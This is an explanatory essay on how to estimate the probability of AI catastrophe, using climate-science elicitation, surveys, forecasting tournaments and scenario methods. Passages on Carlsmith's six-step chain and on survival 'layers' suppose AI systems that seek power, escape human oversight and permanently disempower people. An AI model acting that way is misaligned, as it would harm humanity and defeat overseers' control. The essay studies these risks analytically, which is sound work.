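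### A trend that broke

Forecasters who lack a tested theory often extend trends. One of the steadiest was pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts unseen text. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of 13 models the company had trained since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). He hoped developers would use such figures to agree on shared safety standards.

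In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022, then by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Over the nine months after the break, the fall was about 0.12 on the new trend, compared with less than 0.02 if the old trend had continued.

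Whether the fast decline continues depends on its cause. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the delayed research then produced its gains all at once. If so, the decline could be a period of catching up and may not last. It could also be a lasting change in the pace of research. The two explanations fit the break about equally well but imply very different losses a few years from now.

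Measurement could account for some of it. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Mowshowitz doubts this, though he notes that OpenAI admits to using only a small amount of text.

Other measures also disagree about when progress sped up. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the models became far more useful. Most of that improvement came from later stages of training, which pretraining loss does not cover, as Kaplan explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an earlier acceleration around the arrival of models trained to reason at length, but only in three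 of its four measures. In 2026 the pattern reversed, with a break in the loss that two broad indices of capability do not show, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR researchers hypothesize that this gap arises because models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

Pretraining loss is somewhat like the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. It can be measured precisely, and it comes early in the chain of causes that could lead to harm. Climate researchers can estimate a range of warming from a carbon dioxide concentration, but nobody has a formula for predicting a model's capabilities from its loss, let alone the chance of catastrophe.

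Evidence about AI models also loses value faster than evidence about climate sensitivity. Climate sensitivity is nearly the same quantity it was in 1979, so old measurements remain useful and new ones add to them. Each generation of AI models is new, and evidence about one applies to the next only to the extent that they share methods and data.

Tests of past AI systems are less useful for forecasting if the tendency they measure changes between generations. Suppose that researchers test each generation once for some dangerous tendency, with a typical error of 1 unit. If the tendency never changed, 100 tests would reduce the error of their estimate to 0.1. If it shifts at random by about half a unit between generations, the error in forecasting the next generation's tendency never falls below 0.8, however many generations they have tested. All those tests together are less informative than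 two observations of a fixed quantity. In Weitzman's model, even three observations left the value placed on the future dependent mostly on where the analyst cut off the tail.

More tests of each generation would help, but even perfect tests would leave an error of half a unit. Researchers would also have to know how large the shifts are. An estimate based on OpenAI's pretraining losses between 2022 and 2025 would have been much smaller than the changes in 2026.

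## Asking experts for probabilities

When measurements and theory don't settle a question, analysts can use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts and combining them. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces it to the Delphi method of 1963, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see each other's anonymous answers between rounds. Nuclear regulators adopted structured elicitation to study reactor accidents, and climate scientists have used it since the 1990s.

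Nearly every published probability of an AI catastrophe is also somebody's judgement, but few come from a procedure this careful.

### How an elicitation works

Suppose a coastal planner wants to know how much the Greenland ice sheet will add to sea level. The organisers of an expert panel start by choosing members, often six to twenty, who together cover the relevant specialities and the main schools of thought. A larger panel may add little information if its members all trained on the same model.

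They then define the quantity precisely enough that an answer could be checked, even if it takes until 2100 to find out. For example, instead of "How bad will the melting get?", they might ask "By how many centimetres will Greenland raise the average sea level between 2000 and 2100 if the planet warms by 2°C?"

Most people, including experts, give ranges that are too narrow. Ranges that should contain the truth 90% of the time often contain it only about half the time. Organisers therefore begin with practice questions, so that the experts can see how often their ranges miss the true answer.

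In the interview, each expert gives percentiles, usually the 5th, 50th and 95th. Interviewers tend to ask for the extremes before the middle, because the first number a person says pulls the later ones toward it. They also challenge the estimates. If the expert's 95th percentile is 40 cm, the interviewer might ask them to imagine that the true figure was 60 cm and explain how that happened. Experts who can explain it easily often widen their range. The organisers record these reasons so that others can see which assumptions each estimate depended on.

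The simplest way to combine the answers is to average the probabilities. If one expert gives a 20% chance of more than 30 cm and another gives 2%, the panel's figure is 11%. The physicist David Keith argued in 1996 that organisers often shouldn't combine answers. When experts disagree about the basic science, the average may describe a view that none of them holds, and it hides the disagreement from the person who has to decide.

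### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft, proposed a different approach in 1991. Before asking about the unknown quantity, the organisers ask each expert perhaps ten to twenty calibration questions from the same field. The experts do not know the answers, which the organisers already have or will soon learn.

Three percentiles divide the possible answers into four intervals. For a well-calibrated expert, the truth should fall below the 5th percentile 5% of the time, in each of the two middle intervals 45% of the time, and above the 95th percentile 5% of the time. Call these shares $p_i$ and the shares the expert actually achieves $s_i$. For *N* questions, the mismatch is

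$$D = 2N\sum_i s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a mismatch at least this large by bad luck. (For three percentiles, it comes from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.)

An expert could score well by always giving enormous ranges, so Cooke also measures precision. If $r_i$ is the fraction of the whole plausible range that lies in each interval, the information score for a question is

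$$I = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{r_i}$$

An expert's information score rises as their range gets narrower. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of their information and calibration scores, and experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight.

The table shows three invented experts who each answered 20 questions, on the assumptions that their ranges are in the middle of the plausible values and that the cutoff is 0.05.

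| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four intervals | 1, 10, 8, 1 | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 4, 6, 5, 5 |
| Misses outside the 90% range | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Share of plausible values the range covers | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/10 |
| Calibration | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.0009 |
| Information | 0.37 | 0.95 | 1.76 |
| Weight | 78% | 22% | 0 |

Expert C sounds the most knowledgeable but misses nearly half the time. Suppose A puts the chance that the sea will rise by more than a metre at 10%, B at 2% and C at 0.1%. Cooke's weights give about 8%, twice the plain average of 4%.

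B's low score could still be bad luck, since one in ten perfectly calibrated experts would do as badly on 20 questions. But overconfidence is common enough to make the test useful. Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies and found that most experts failed the test at the 5% level. In most of the studies, weighting experts by performance also did better than weighting them equally on questions that the organisers had held back. The method relies on the calibration questions resembling the real one, though. A glaciologist who knows how much ice Greenland lost last year may not know how the ice sheet will behave in a climate nobody has observed.

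### Climate elicitations and later evidence

Granger Morgan and Keith (1995) interviewed 16 leading American climate scientists, each of whom drew a probability distribution for climate sensitivity. Most centred their distributions on roughly 2 to 4°C, but one was almost certain that sensitivity was below 1°C. Averaging all 16 distributions would have given about a 6% probability of a sensitivity below 1°C even if the other 15 experts had ruled that out, which illustrates Keith's complaint about averaging. On other quantities, such as temperature differences between the equator and the poles, the experts disagreed more than official reports had suggested.

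Later evidence supports most of the experts' estimates. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment gives a range of 2.5 to 4°C for climate sensitivity, which is where the majority had put theirs, and the one expert who disagreed now looks wrong. The panel was less successful at predicting the progress of research. Morgan and Keith concluded that research was unlikely to reduce the uncertainty dramatically within a few decades. That held for 25 years, until researchers combined their evidence and cut the range by about half.

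Kirsten Zickfeld and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2010 with 14 scientists. Ten gave more than a 17% chance that sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C, and most expected only modest progress over the next 20 years. Current assessments imply a chance of about 5 to 10%. The experts seem to have overestimated this chance and underestimated how soon evidence would lower it, though nobody has measured the true sensitivity.

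Elmar Kriegler and colleagues (2009) asked about tipping points instead of a continuous quantity. They obtained probabilities from 43 scientists for five events: a major change in the Atlantic overturning circulation, the loss of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, dieback of the Amazon rainforest, and a shift toward more persistent El Niño conditions. Experts who were too uncertain to give a single number could give a range, such as 10 to 40%. From the lower ends of these ranges, they calculated that the chance of triggering at least one event was at least 16% if the planet warmed by 2 to 4°C above its temperature in 2000, and at least 56% if it warmed by more than 4°C.

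Those lower limits now look cautious. In 2022 David Armstrong McKay and colleagues reviewed the evidence and put the most likely threshold for both ice sheets at about 1.5°C above preindustrial temperatures, below Kriegler's middle range of warming. They did not count El Niño, one of Kriegler's five systems, as a tipping element. But this compares two sets of judgements, since no one has watched any of the five systems tip.

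Jonathan Bamber and colleagues (2019) used Cooke's method to estimate how much the ice sheets will add to sea level. They tested 22 experts on calibration questions about ice and climate, at one workshop in the United States and one in Europe. For 2°C of warming, the weighted panel expected the ice sheets to add 26 cm by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 81 cm. For 5°C, the figures were 51 cm and 178 cm. Bamber and Willy Aspinall had run a similar study several years earlier. The experts had become more uncertain since then because they had learned of new ways in which ice might collapse.

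We can't yet tell from observations whether these figures are accurate. The ice sheets added about 2.1 cm to sea level between 1992 and 2020. Reaching 26 cm over the century would require an average rate about three and a half times as high, and the experts expected such an acceleration. If the worst outcomes come from instabilities late in the century, we could learn little about them from decades of modest melting.

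Forecasts of technology can be tested sooner, and experts have done less well at them. Jing Meng and colleagues (2021) compared experts' forecasts of the costs of six energy technologies with the actual costs in 2019. The actual costs fell within the 90% ranges from simple extrapolations of past trends much more often than within the experts' 90% ranges. Both methods usually underestimated how fast costs would fall.

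### What surveys and panels say about AI

The best-known estimates of AI risk are individuals' personal judgments. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) repeats a list that puts the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton both at 50%. Such lists leave out how each person defined the risk, so the same person can appear at 50% or at 20% depending on the definition. In 2023, for example, Christiano published separate estimates of 46% for humanity irreversibly spoiling its future within ten years of building powerful AI, 22% for an AI takeover, and 20% for most people dying within those ten years.

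In a survey, at least, all the experts answer the same question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. Some of them estimated the chance that advances in AI will one day cause human extinction or a similarly lasting and severe loss of human power. The median estimate was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the mean as 16.2%.

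About 15% of those invited took part in the survey, and critics suspected that worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, responds in its *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that about 95% of those who started it finished, and that people who had thought little about the subject gave the same median of 5%. This makes it unlikely that a few committed activists produced the result. Selection can be very strong where nobody guards against it. In *Views on AI Existential Risk*, people who came to a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question.

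The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. In the survey, one group forecast when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and another forecast when they could do every *occupation*. The first group's forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047, and the second group's in 2116. On the task question, researchers who named a year for a given probability expected the milestone in 17 years, while those who gave a probability for a given year expected it in 34. One version of the extinction question covered only disasters caused by an inability to control AI. The median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for disasters from AI in general, even though the general question includes everything in the narrow one.

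An even larger effect appeared in a study of the public. According to AI Impacts, people gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower when the organisers showed them examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts doubts that AI researchers would respond the same way, since people who mean 0.0001% would presumably round to 0 or 1%, not to 5%. That doubt is reasonable, but a climate elicitation would have trained its experts to work with such small probabilities before asking for their estimates.

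The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 came closer to a full elicitation. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people. Some were experts on AI, climate, nuclear war or pandemics, and others were "superforecasters", who had done unusually well at predicting political and economic events. They spent months exchanging arguments and could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds.

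The next table compares the tournament, the survey and a newer panel. "Catastrophe" here means more than 10% of people die within five years because of AI. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* gives the tournament's medians.

| Respondents | Event | By | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | no deadline | 5% |
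| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Catastrophe | 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Catastrophe | 2100 | 2.1% |
| Experts, 2026 panel, if AI progress is slow | Catastrophe | 2100 | 2% |
| Experts, 2026 panel, if AI progress is rapid | Catastrophe | 2100 | 10% |

Members of each group disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. A quarter of the tournament's AI experts put the chance of extinction at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute chose 22 people for their opposing views and had them work through the disagreement together. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Much of the gap came from different general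 views about how the world works, such as how quickly societies change and how well they adapt, rather than from different expectations about AI in the next few years.

The 2026 figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of 339 experts who make forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's answers, given in May and June 2026, to questions about catastrophic risk under two assumptions about AI progress by 2030. AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario, and it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks in the rapid one. The experts put the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% in the slow scenario and 1% in the rapid one.

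Asking under stated conditions is an improvement because it separates disagreement about the pace of AI from disagreement about its dangers. Climate elicitations do the same when they specify the amount of warming. Combining the answers into one estimate still requires a probability for each scenario. With only these two scenarios and a 25% chance of the rapid one, the risk of catastrophe by 2100 would be about 4%. This step is easy to get wrong. For example, the panel's first report presented answers as probabilities of slow or rapid progress, although the question had asked what share of panelists would later choose each description. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report after readers objected.

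Panels also disagree with one another. University of Queensland (2026) summarises a Delphi study of 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody acted. If the 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave at most a 25% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2031. Some of the gap arises because the Delphi experts assumed no new action and because the two panels used different definitions. The Delphi study counted losses of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, and losses from fraud or false information can build up without any single event. Even so, it is hard to believe that both panels are well calibrated.

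### Breaking the question into steps

An expert who can't say how likely an AI catastrophe is may be able to estimate the probability of each step toward one. Joseph Carlsmith divided the path to catastrophe into six steps, in a model that *'Dissolving' AI Risk* borrowed. He gave these probabilities for the period up to 2070, each on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability |
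|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans strategically and has advanced abilities | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 40% |
| Some dangerous systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| They permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

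The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The Modelling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) turned this chain into an interactive model. Users can enter their own probabilities or those of the researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's report. The reviewers' median result was about 9%, and some left steps blank because they rejected how he had divided the problem. Users can also combine the chain's result with outside evidence, such as the record of past predictions of doom. For example, if a user gets 9% from the chain and 1% from the outside evidence, and gives the chain three times as much weight, the combined estimate is 7%.

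With such a model, two people can find the step on which they disagree. But the steps are less clear than they look. People who discussed the MTAIR model noticed that the third step could be true even if some developers build safe systems. Those systems might help contain the dangerous ones, so anyone estimating the fourth and fifth steps has to average over many different scenarios. The chain also covers only one kind of disaster, so the probabilities of others, such as misuse and the gradual loss of human influence, would have to be added.

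In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity could survive: AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy it, people ban AI, AI's goals turn out to be harmless, or people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Destruction here includes a lasting loss of human autonomy, and the estimate covers the next few thousand years. If each has a 50% chance of working when the previous ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. The risk is 66% if each chance is 10%, and 0.01% if each is 90%.

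They conclude that anyone who puts the risk below 5% must be very confident in at least some of the four. For example, someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI will arrive must give at least a 75% chance that its goals or human oversight will then prevent disaster. The arithmetic is right, but whether 75% is too confident depends on arguments about AI that multiplication can't supply. The ranges are also wide. A person who gives each layer between 5% and 25% gets a risk between 32% and 81%. (Cappelen and colleagues give 24% for the lower figure, which looks like a slip.)

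Grossi (2025) objects in *What are the odds?* that the layers depend on each other. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if that AI has acceptable goals. If such methods account for half of oversight's 50% chance of success, that chance falls to 25% once alignment has failed. This raises the total risk by half, from 6.25% to 9.4%. Counting a ban as another form of oversight raises the risk to 10.4%.

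Strictly, the formula already allows for this, because it uses the chance that each layer works given that the others have failed. Grossi argues that people who fill it in with 50% "out of ignorance" will overlook the connections between layers. His refinements also show how little the 50% means, since each one changes the answer without adding any facts about AI. The choice of framing changes the answer too. Six steps toward disaster at 50% each give a risk of 1.6%, while four things that must all go right for humanity to survive, also at 50% each, give a risk of 94%.

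Grossi's other objection is that there may be ways of surviving that nobody has thought of. Adding one unknown way with a 50% chance halves the risk to 3.1%, and adding four such ways reduces it to 0.4%. Nobody can count the unknown ways, so he doubts that any overall number or range is justified. That seems too strong if it means all numbers are equally good. An argument against one of the known ways should still raise the estimate, whatever the unknown ones contribute.

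### Estimating narrower harms

Eliciting probabilities from experts is easier when the harm has happened before. SaferAI, a French non-profit, has concentrated on harms such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that an estimate needs a detailed scenario, which traces the path from the source of danger to the harm, and a probability and severity for the steps. It notes that developers mostly publish tests of what their models can do. Test scores are only a starting input for estimating harm.

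For a ransomware attack on a small company, the scenario might include how many criminal groups try, how often they attack, how likely each stage is to succeed, and how much a successful attack costs. Police records and insurance claims provide a baseline without AI. Experts then estimate how much AI of a given ability would change each number. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a protocol called IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts answer privately, compare their reasons, and answer again. For each number, they give the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess, and finally how sure they are that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. This order is meant to reduce overconfidence.

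To give the experts something concrete to picture, the organisers describe an AI system by the hardest task it can complete on a standard test. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) tried using this approach to link test scores to risk. The organisers can then estimate a new model's risk from its test results without interviewing experts again, as long as the experts were right about what the scores mean outside the test.

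Interviews take time, and AI changes quickly, so SaferAI also asked language models to stand in for the experts. In one ransomware scenario, the models' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, according to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Small errors in the same direction can compound. If each of six probabilities were 6% too low, their product would be 31% too low. The models may have underestimated the total in this way. Unlike the human experts, the models also sometimes gave a more capable attacker a smaller advantage than a less capable one.

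People can find out when these models are wrong. If one estimates ransomware losses at ten times their actual level, insurers will notice within a year or two. Most analyses of catastrophic AI risk don't even give explicit probabilities. The workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) observes that they usually convey uncertainty through narrative, which makes them hard to use for setting thresholds or comparing precautions.

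### The case against using the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore probabilities of extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they describe three ways a forecaster could justify a number to a sceptic, including past cases and a reliable theory. Astronomers have both for asteroids, since they have observed thousands of small impacts and can calculate how much dust a large one would throw up. AI forecasters have no reliable theory, and no past case resembles losing control of an AI more capable than humans.

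That leaves the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record can't justify trusting that judgement on small risks, because ordinary scoring barely detects people who exaggerate them. They imagine two forecasters who each predict many events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always gives the exact probability, and the other does too, except that they say 1% whenever the true probability is lower. They calculate that each forecaster would need to make about 100 million forecasts to give the better one a 95% chance of getting the better score under the logarithmic score, which rewards the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Under the Brier score, which penalises the squared error, each would need about a trillion.

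Let *ε* be the 1% floor. The two forecasters differ only on the fraction *ε* of events whose true probability is below it. On those events, the better forecaster gains an average of about *ε*/4 under the logarithmic score, so the average gain over all events is about *ε*²/4, or 0.000025 per forecast. Luck makes individual scores vary by far more than that. Its effect on the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so the number needed to tell the forecasters apart grows as 1/*ε*⁴. Under the Brier score, it grows as 1/*ε*⁶.

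These enormous numbers assume that the two forecasters predict different events. If they predict the same events, their scores differ only where one of them rounds up to 1%, so most of the luck cancels out and roughly 100,000 forecasts are enough under either score. Someone who looked only at the events to which the second forecaster gave 1% would need about 1,000 of them. If those forecasts were right, about ten of the events would happen, but only about five actually would.

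Larger exaggerations are easier to catch. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to events that really have a one-in-a-million chance. If 1% were correct, the probability of seeing none of them in 300 cases would be only 5%. Insurers and engineers can detect exaggerated tail risks for floods and equipment failures, but nobody can do this for AI extinction because there aren't 300 comparable cases.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect these estimates to be too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that happens, so forecasters with a vague range in mind have a reason to report a number toward its upper end. This last argument is weaker than it seems because, as they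 acknowledge in a note, the score rewards forecasters for reporting the mean of their range. The mean is also the right number for a decision about a single event, even when it is far above the median.

Their central objection is political. They argue that a state that restricts what people may build owes them a justification they can examine, and that a skilled forecaster's estimate of 3% doesn't provide one.

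AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* that any decision about whether to regulate a technology is a bet on the future, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. The experts' answers also corrected the false belief that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned against its 1986 launch without evidence from large statistical trials. When doing nothing is one of the options, people have to use rough probabilities because they have no others.

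Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on their own forecasts. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is no easier to verify than the claims they reject. They answer, in effect, that the burden of proof falls on those who want to limit people's freedom. That is a serious principle, but it treats building a dangerous technology as a private matter, when people who never agreed to the risk would also bear it. Their argument works best against a policy that would be right if the risk were 3% and wrong if it were 0.4%, and is much weaker against policies that make sense at either figure, which they also recommend.

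### Does skill on short-run questions carry over?

The tournament's early results provide a first check on whether good forecasters agree about extinction. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Individuals in both groups did much better than members of the public, but they did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

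Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. Both groups expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much in 2024 as the machines actually did. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. On three other tests of AI, the experts also gave the actual result two to three and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did.

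Those four results probably reflect a single surprise, that language models improved faster than expected, in which case they favour the experts' view of AI progress by roughly 4 to 1. If the results were independent, the ratio would be about 65 to 1. But they concern how fast AI improves, while the disagreement about extinction is mostly about what happens afterwards. Reweighting the two groups' median estimates of extinction risk in the experts' favour would also raise the average only from 1.7% with equal weights to 2.5% with weights of 4 to 1, or 3% with weights of 65 to 1.

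The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between individual participants' accuracy on the questions whose answers are now known and their beliefs about extinction. The most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried than the rest. The study could have missed a modest relationship, because it had only 38 such questions and many were about quantities that change slowly. Still, nobody can currently settle the dispute by citing the views of the better forecasters.

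AI systems are now good forecasters too. Ben Wilson's "FutureEval Summer 2026 Results" (December 2026) reports that ten professionals on the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, on questions from May to August 2026. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025. Bots could also answer thousands of calibration questions, far more than any human panel. But they have shown their skill on questions that resolve within months, where news and past frequencies help. On extinction, they would have to rely on the same arguments as everyone else, and models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes.

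Cooke's method would need calibration questions that resemble the steps toward a catastrophe. Some already exist for the growth of AI abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked its panel about METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, a question with a clear answer within months. Another question comes from mathematics. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that within 27 years AI could solve a problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In a 2025 survey, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one by 2040, and another quarter gave 30%. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis. This result favours the first group over the second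 by 2.7 to 1, which is informative but far from decisive.

Other questions could test what experts know about harm. The 2026 panel forecast that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, nearly $21 billion in 2025, would reach $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress was slow and $31 billion if it was rapid. It also forecast how people would respond, giving a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models. Such questions need precise wording, because this suspension didn't count as restricting an initial release when the models had already been released.

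Twenty questions of each kind would be enough to identify experts who are as overconfident as Expert C above. The organisers could then weight experts separately on each step, so that someone who predicts capabilities well but misjudges governments would get much more weight on capabilities than on governments. Calibration questions cannot test the experts' judgement on the last steps, such as whether an AI system able to overpower humanity would do so, so those answers could be judged only by the reasons given for them.

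## Scenario sets and model ensembles

Forecasting sea level in 2100 requires an assumption about how much carbon dioxide people will emit by then. Climate researchers write down several such assumptions, which together form a scenario set. They then run each scenario through many climate models, called a model ensemble, because the models predict different responses to the same emissions.

The table shows an invented example, with the warming by 2100 in °C for three scenarios and four models.

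| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low emissions | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Medium emissions | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| High emissions | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 5.0 |

Each column shows how much people's choices matter, and each row shows how much the models disagree. The share of cells above a given temperature can change without any new evidence about the climate, so it should not be read as a probability. Three of the twelve cells, or 25%, are above 3.5°C. If the developers of Model D released a second, nearly identical version, the share would rise to 33%. If the scenario writers dropped the high scenario instead, it would fall to 12.5%.

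### How researchers build climate scenarios

The IPCC's 2000 scenario set began with four stories about the coming century. They differed in whether the world became more integrated or more regional and whether people put economic growth or the environment first. Researchers used six computer models to turn the stories into 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions.

Its successors, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), also start from stories, but arrange them by how hard it would be to cut emissions and how hard it would be to adapt to a warmer climate.

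| Pathway | Story | Cutting emissions | Adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1 | Sustainable development | easier | easier |
| SSP2 | Middle of the road | medium | medium |
| SSP3 | Rivalry between regions | hard | hard |
| SSP4 | Growing inequality | easier | hard |
| SSP5 | Growth based on fossil fuels | hard | easier |

Demographers and economists translate each story into figures for population, education, cities and income. Other teams use integrated assessment models, which link the economy to energy and land use, to work out the emissions that would follow without climate policy. They then add policies, such as a carbon price, until the forcing in 2100 falls to a chosen level. In SSP2-4.5, for example, the 2 identifies the story and the 4.5 is the forcing in watts per square metre. An older set, the Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), was labelled by forcing alone, as in RCP8.5.

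Very different societies can produce the same forcing. RCP8.5 assumes 12 billion people, slow income growth and a shift toward coal, whereas SSP5-8.5 assumes low population growth and high incomes. But not every society can produce every level of forcing. Several models could reach 8.5 W/m² only under SSP5, and could not get down to 2.6 W/m² under SSP3.

The basic pathways deliberately leave out climate damage as well as climate policy, since a researcher studying crop losses would otherwise count those losses twice. The pathways also include little about AI. The Stockholm Environment Institute summarises a commentary warning that AI could affect every driver in the SSPs and quickly make them obsolete.

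### The dispute over probabilities

The IPCC's refusal to attach probabilities to its 2000 scenarios started a debate in the journal *Nature*. Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, argued that people have to assess how likely warming is before they can combat it. Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), the latter of whom had led the scenario team, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess which is most likely.

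The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) gives arguments for and against having experts assign probabilities to scenarios. If experts don't assign them, decision-makers will do it themselves, without the techniques that experts use to control bias. But under deep uncertainty, an expert's probability may misrepresent how little anyone knows.

Counting published scenarios doesn't show how likely an outcome is. The researchers who chose RCP8.5 placed it at about the 90th percentile of the forcing levels in the literature of 2007. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* (Sarofim, Smith and colleagues, 2024) points out that this didn't mean a 10% chance that forcing would exceed it, because nobody had designed the scenarios to be equally likely. The scenarios weren't independent either. About ten teams had produced more than 500 of them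 in five years, according to slides by Van Vuuren and Riahi (2014).

To estimate probabilities, Sarofim and colleagues took 10,000 emissions paths, based on expert elicitation about population, economic growth and emissions per unit of output, and ran each through a simple climate model with 1,001 settings. Only 0.03% of the paths had higher carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 than SSP5-8.5. The chance of exceeding SSP3-7.0, in which emissions that year are a third lower, was 1.2%. Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus, who focused on uncertainty about economic growth, had earlier estimated a 35% chance of exceeding RCP8.5.

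Estimates that far apart support Grubler and Nakicenovic's doubts about any single number, but they don't show that scenarios are better without probabilities. The later history of RCP8.5 suggests that they may not be.

### "Business as usual"

RCP8.5 began as a high-emissions scenario, but many researchers and journalists called it "business as usual", meaning the path the world would follow without further climate policy. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) describes the dispute that followed. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* in 2020 that the label was misleading. In RCP8.5, coal emissions grow fivefold by 2100, but global coal use seemed to have peaked already. Hausfather and Peters expected about 3°C of warming under current policies, compared with about 5°C in the highest scenario. They also thought that presenting the worst case as the expected one encouraged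 defeatism and made climate action look more expensive than it was.

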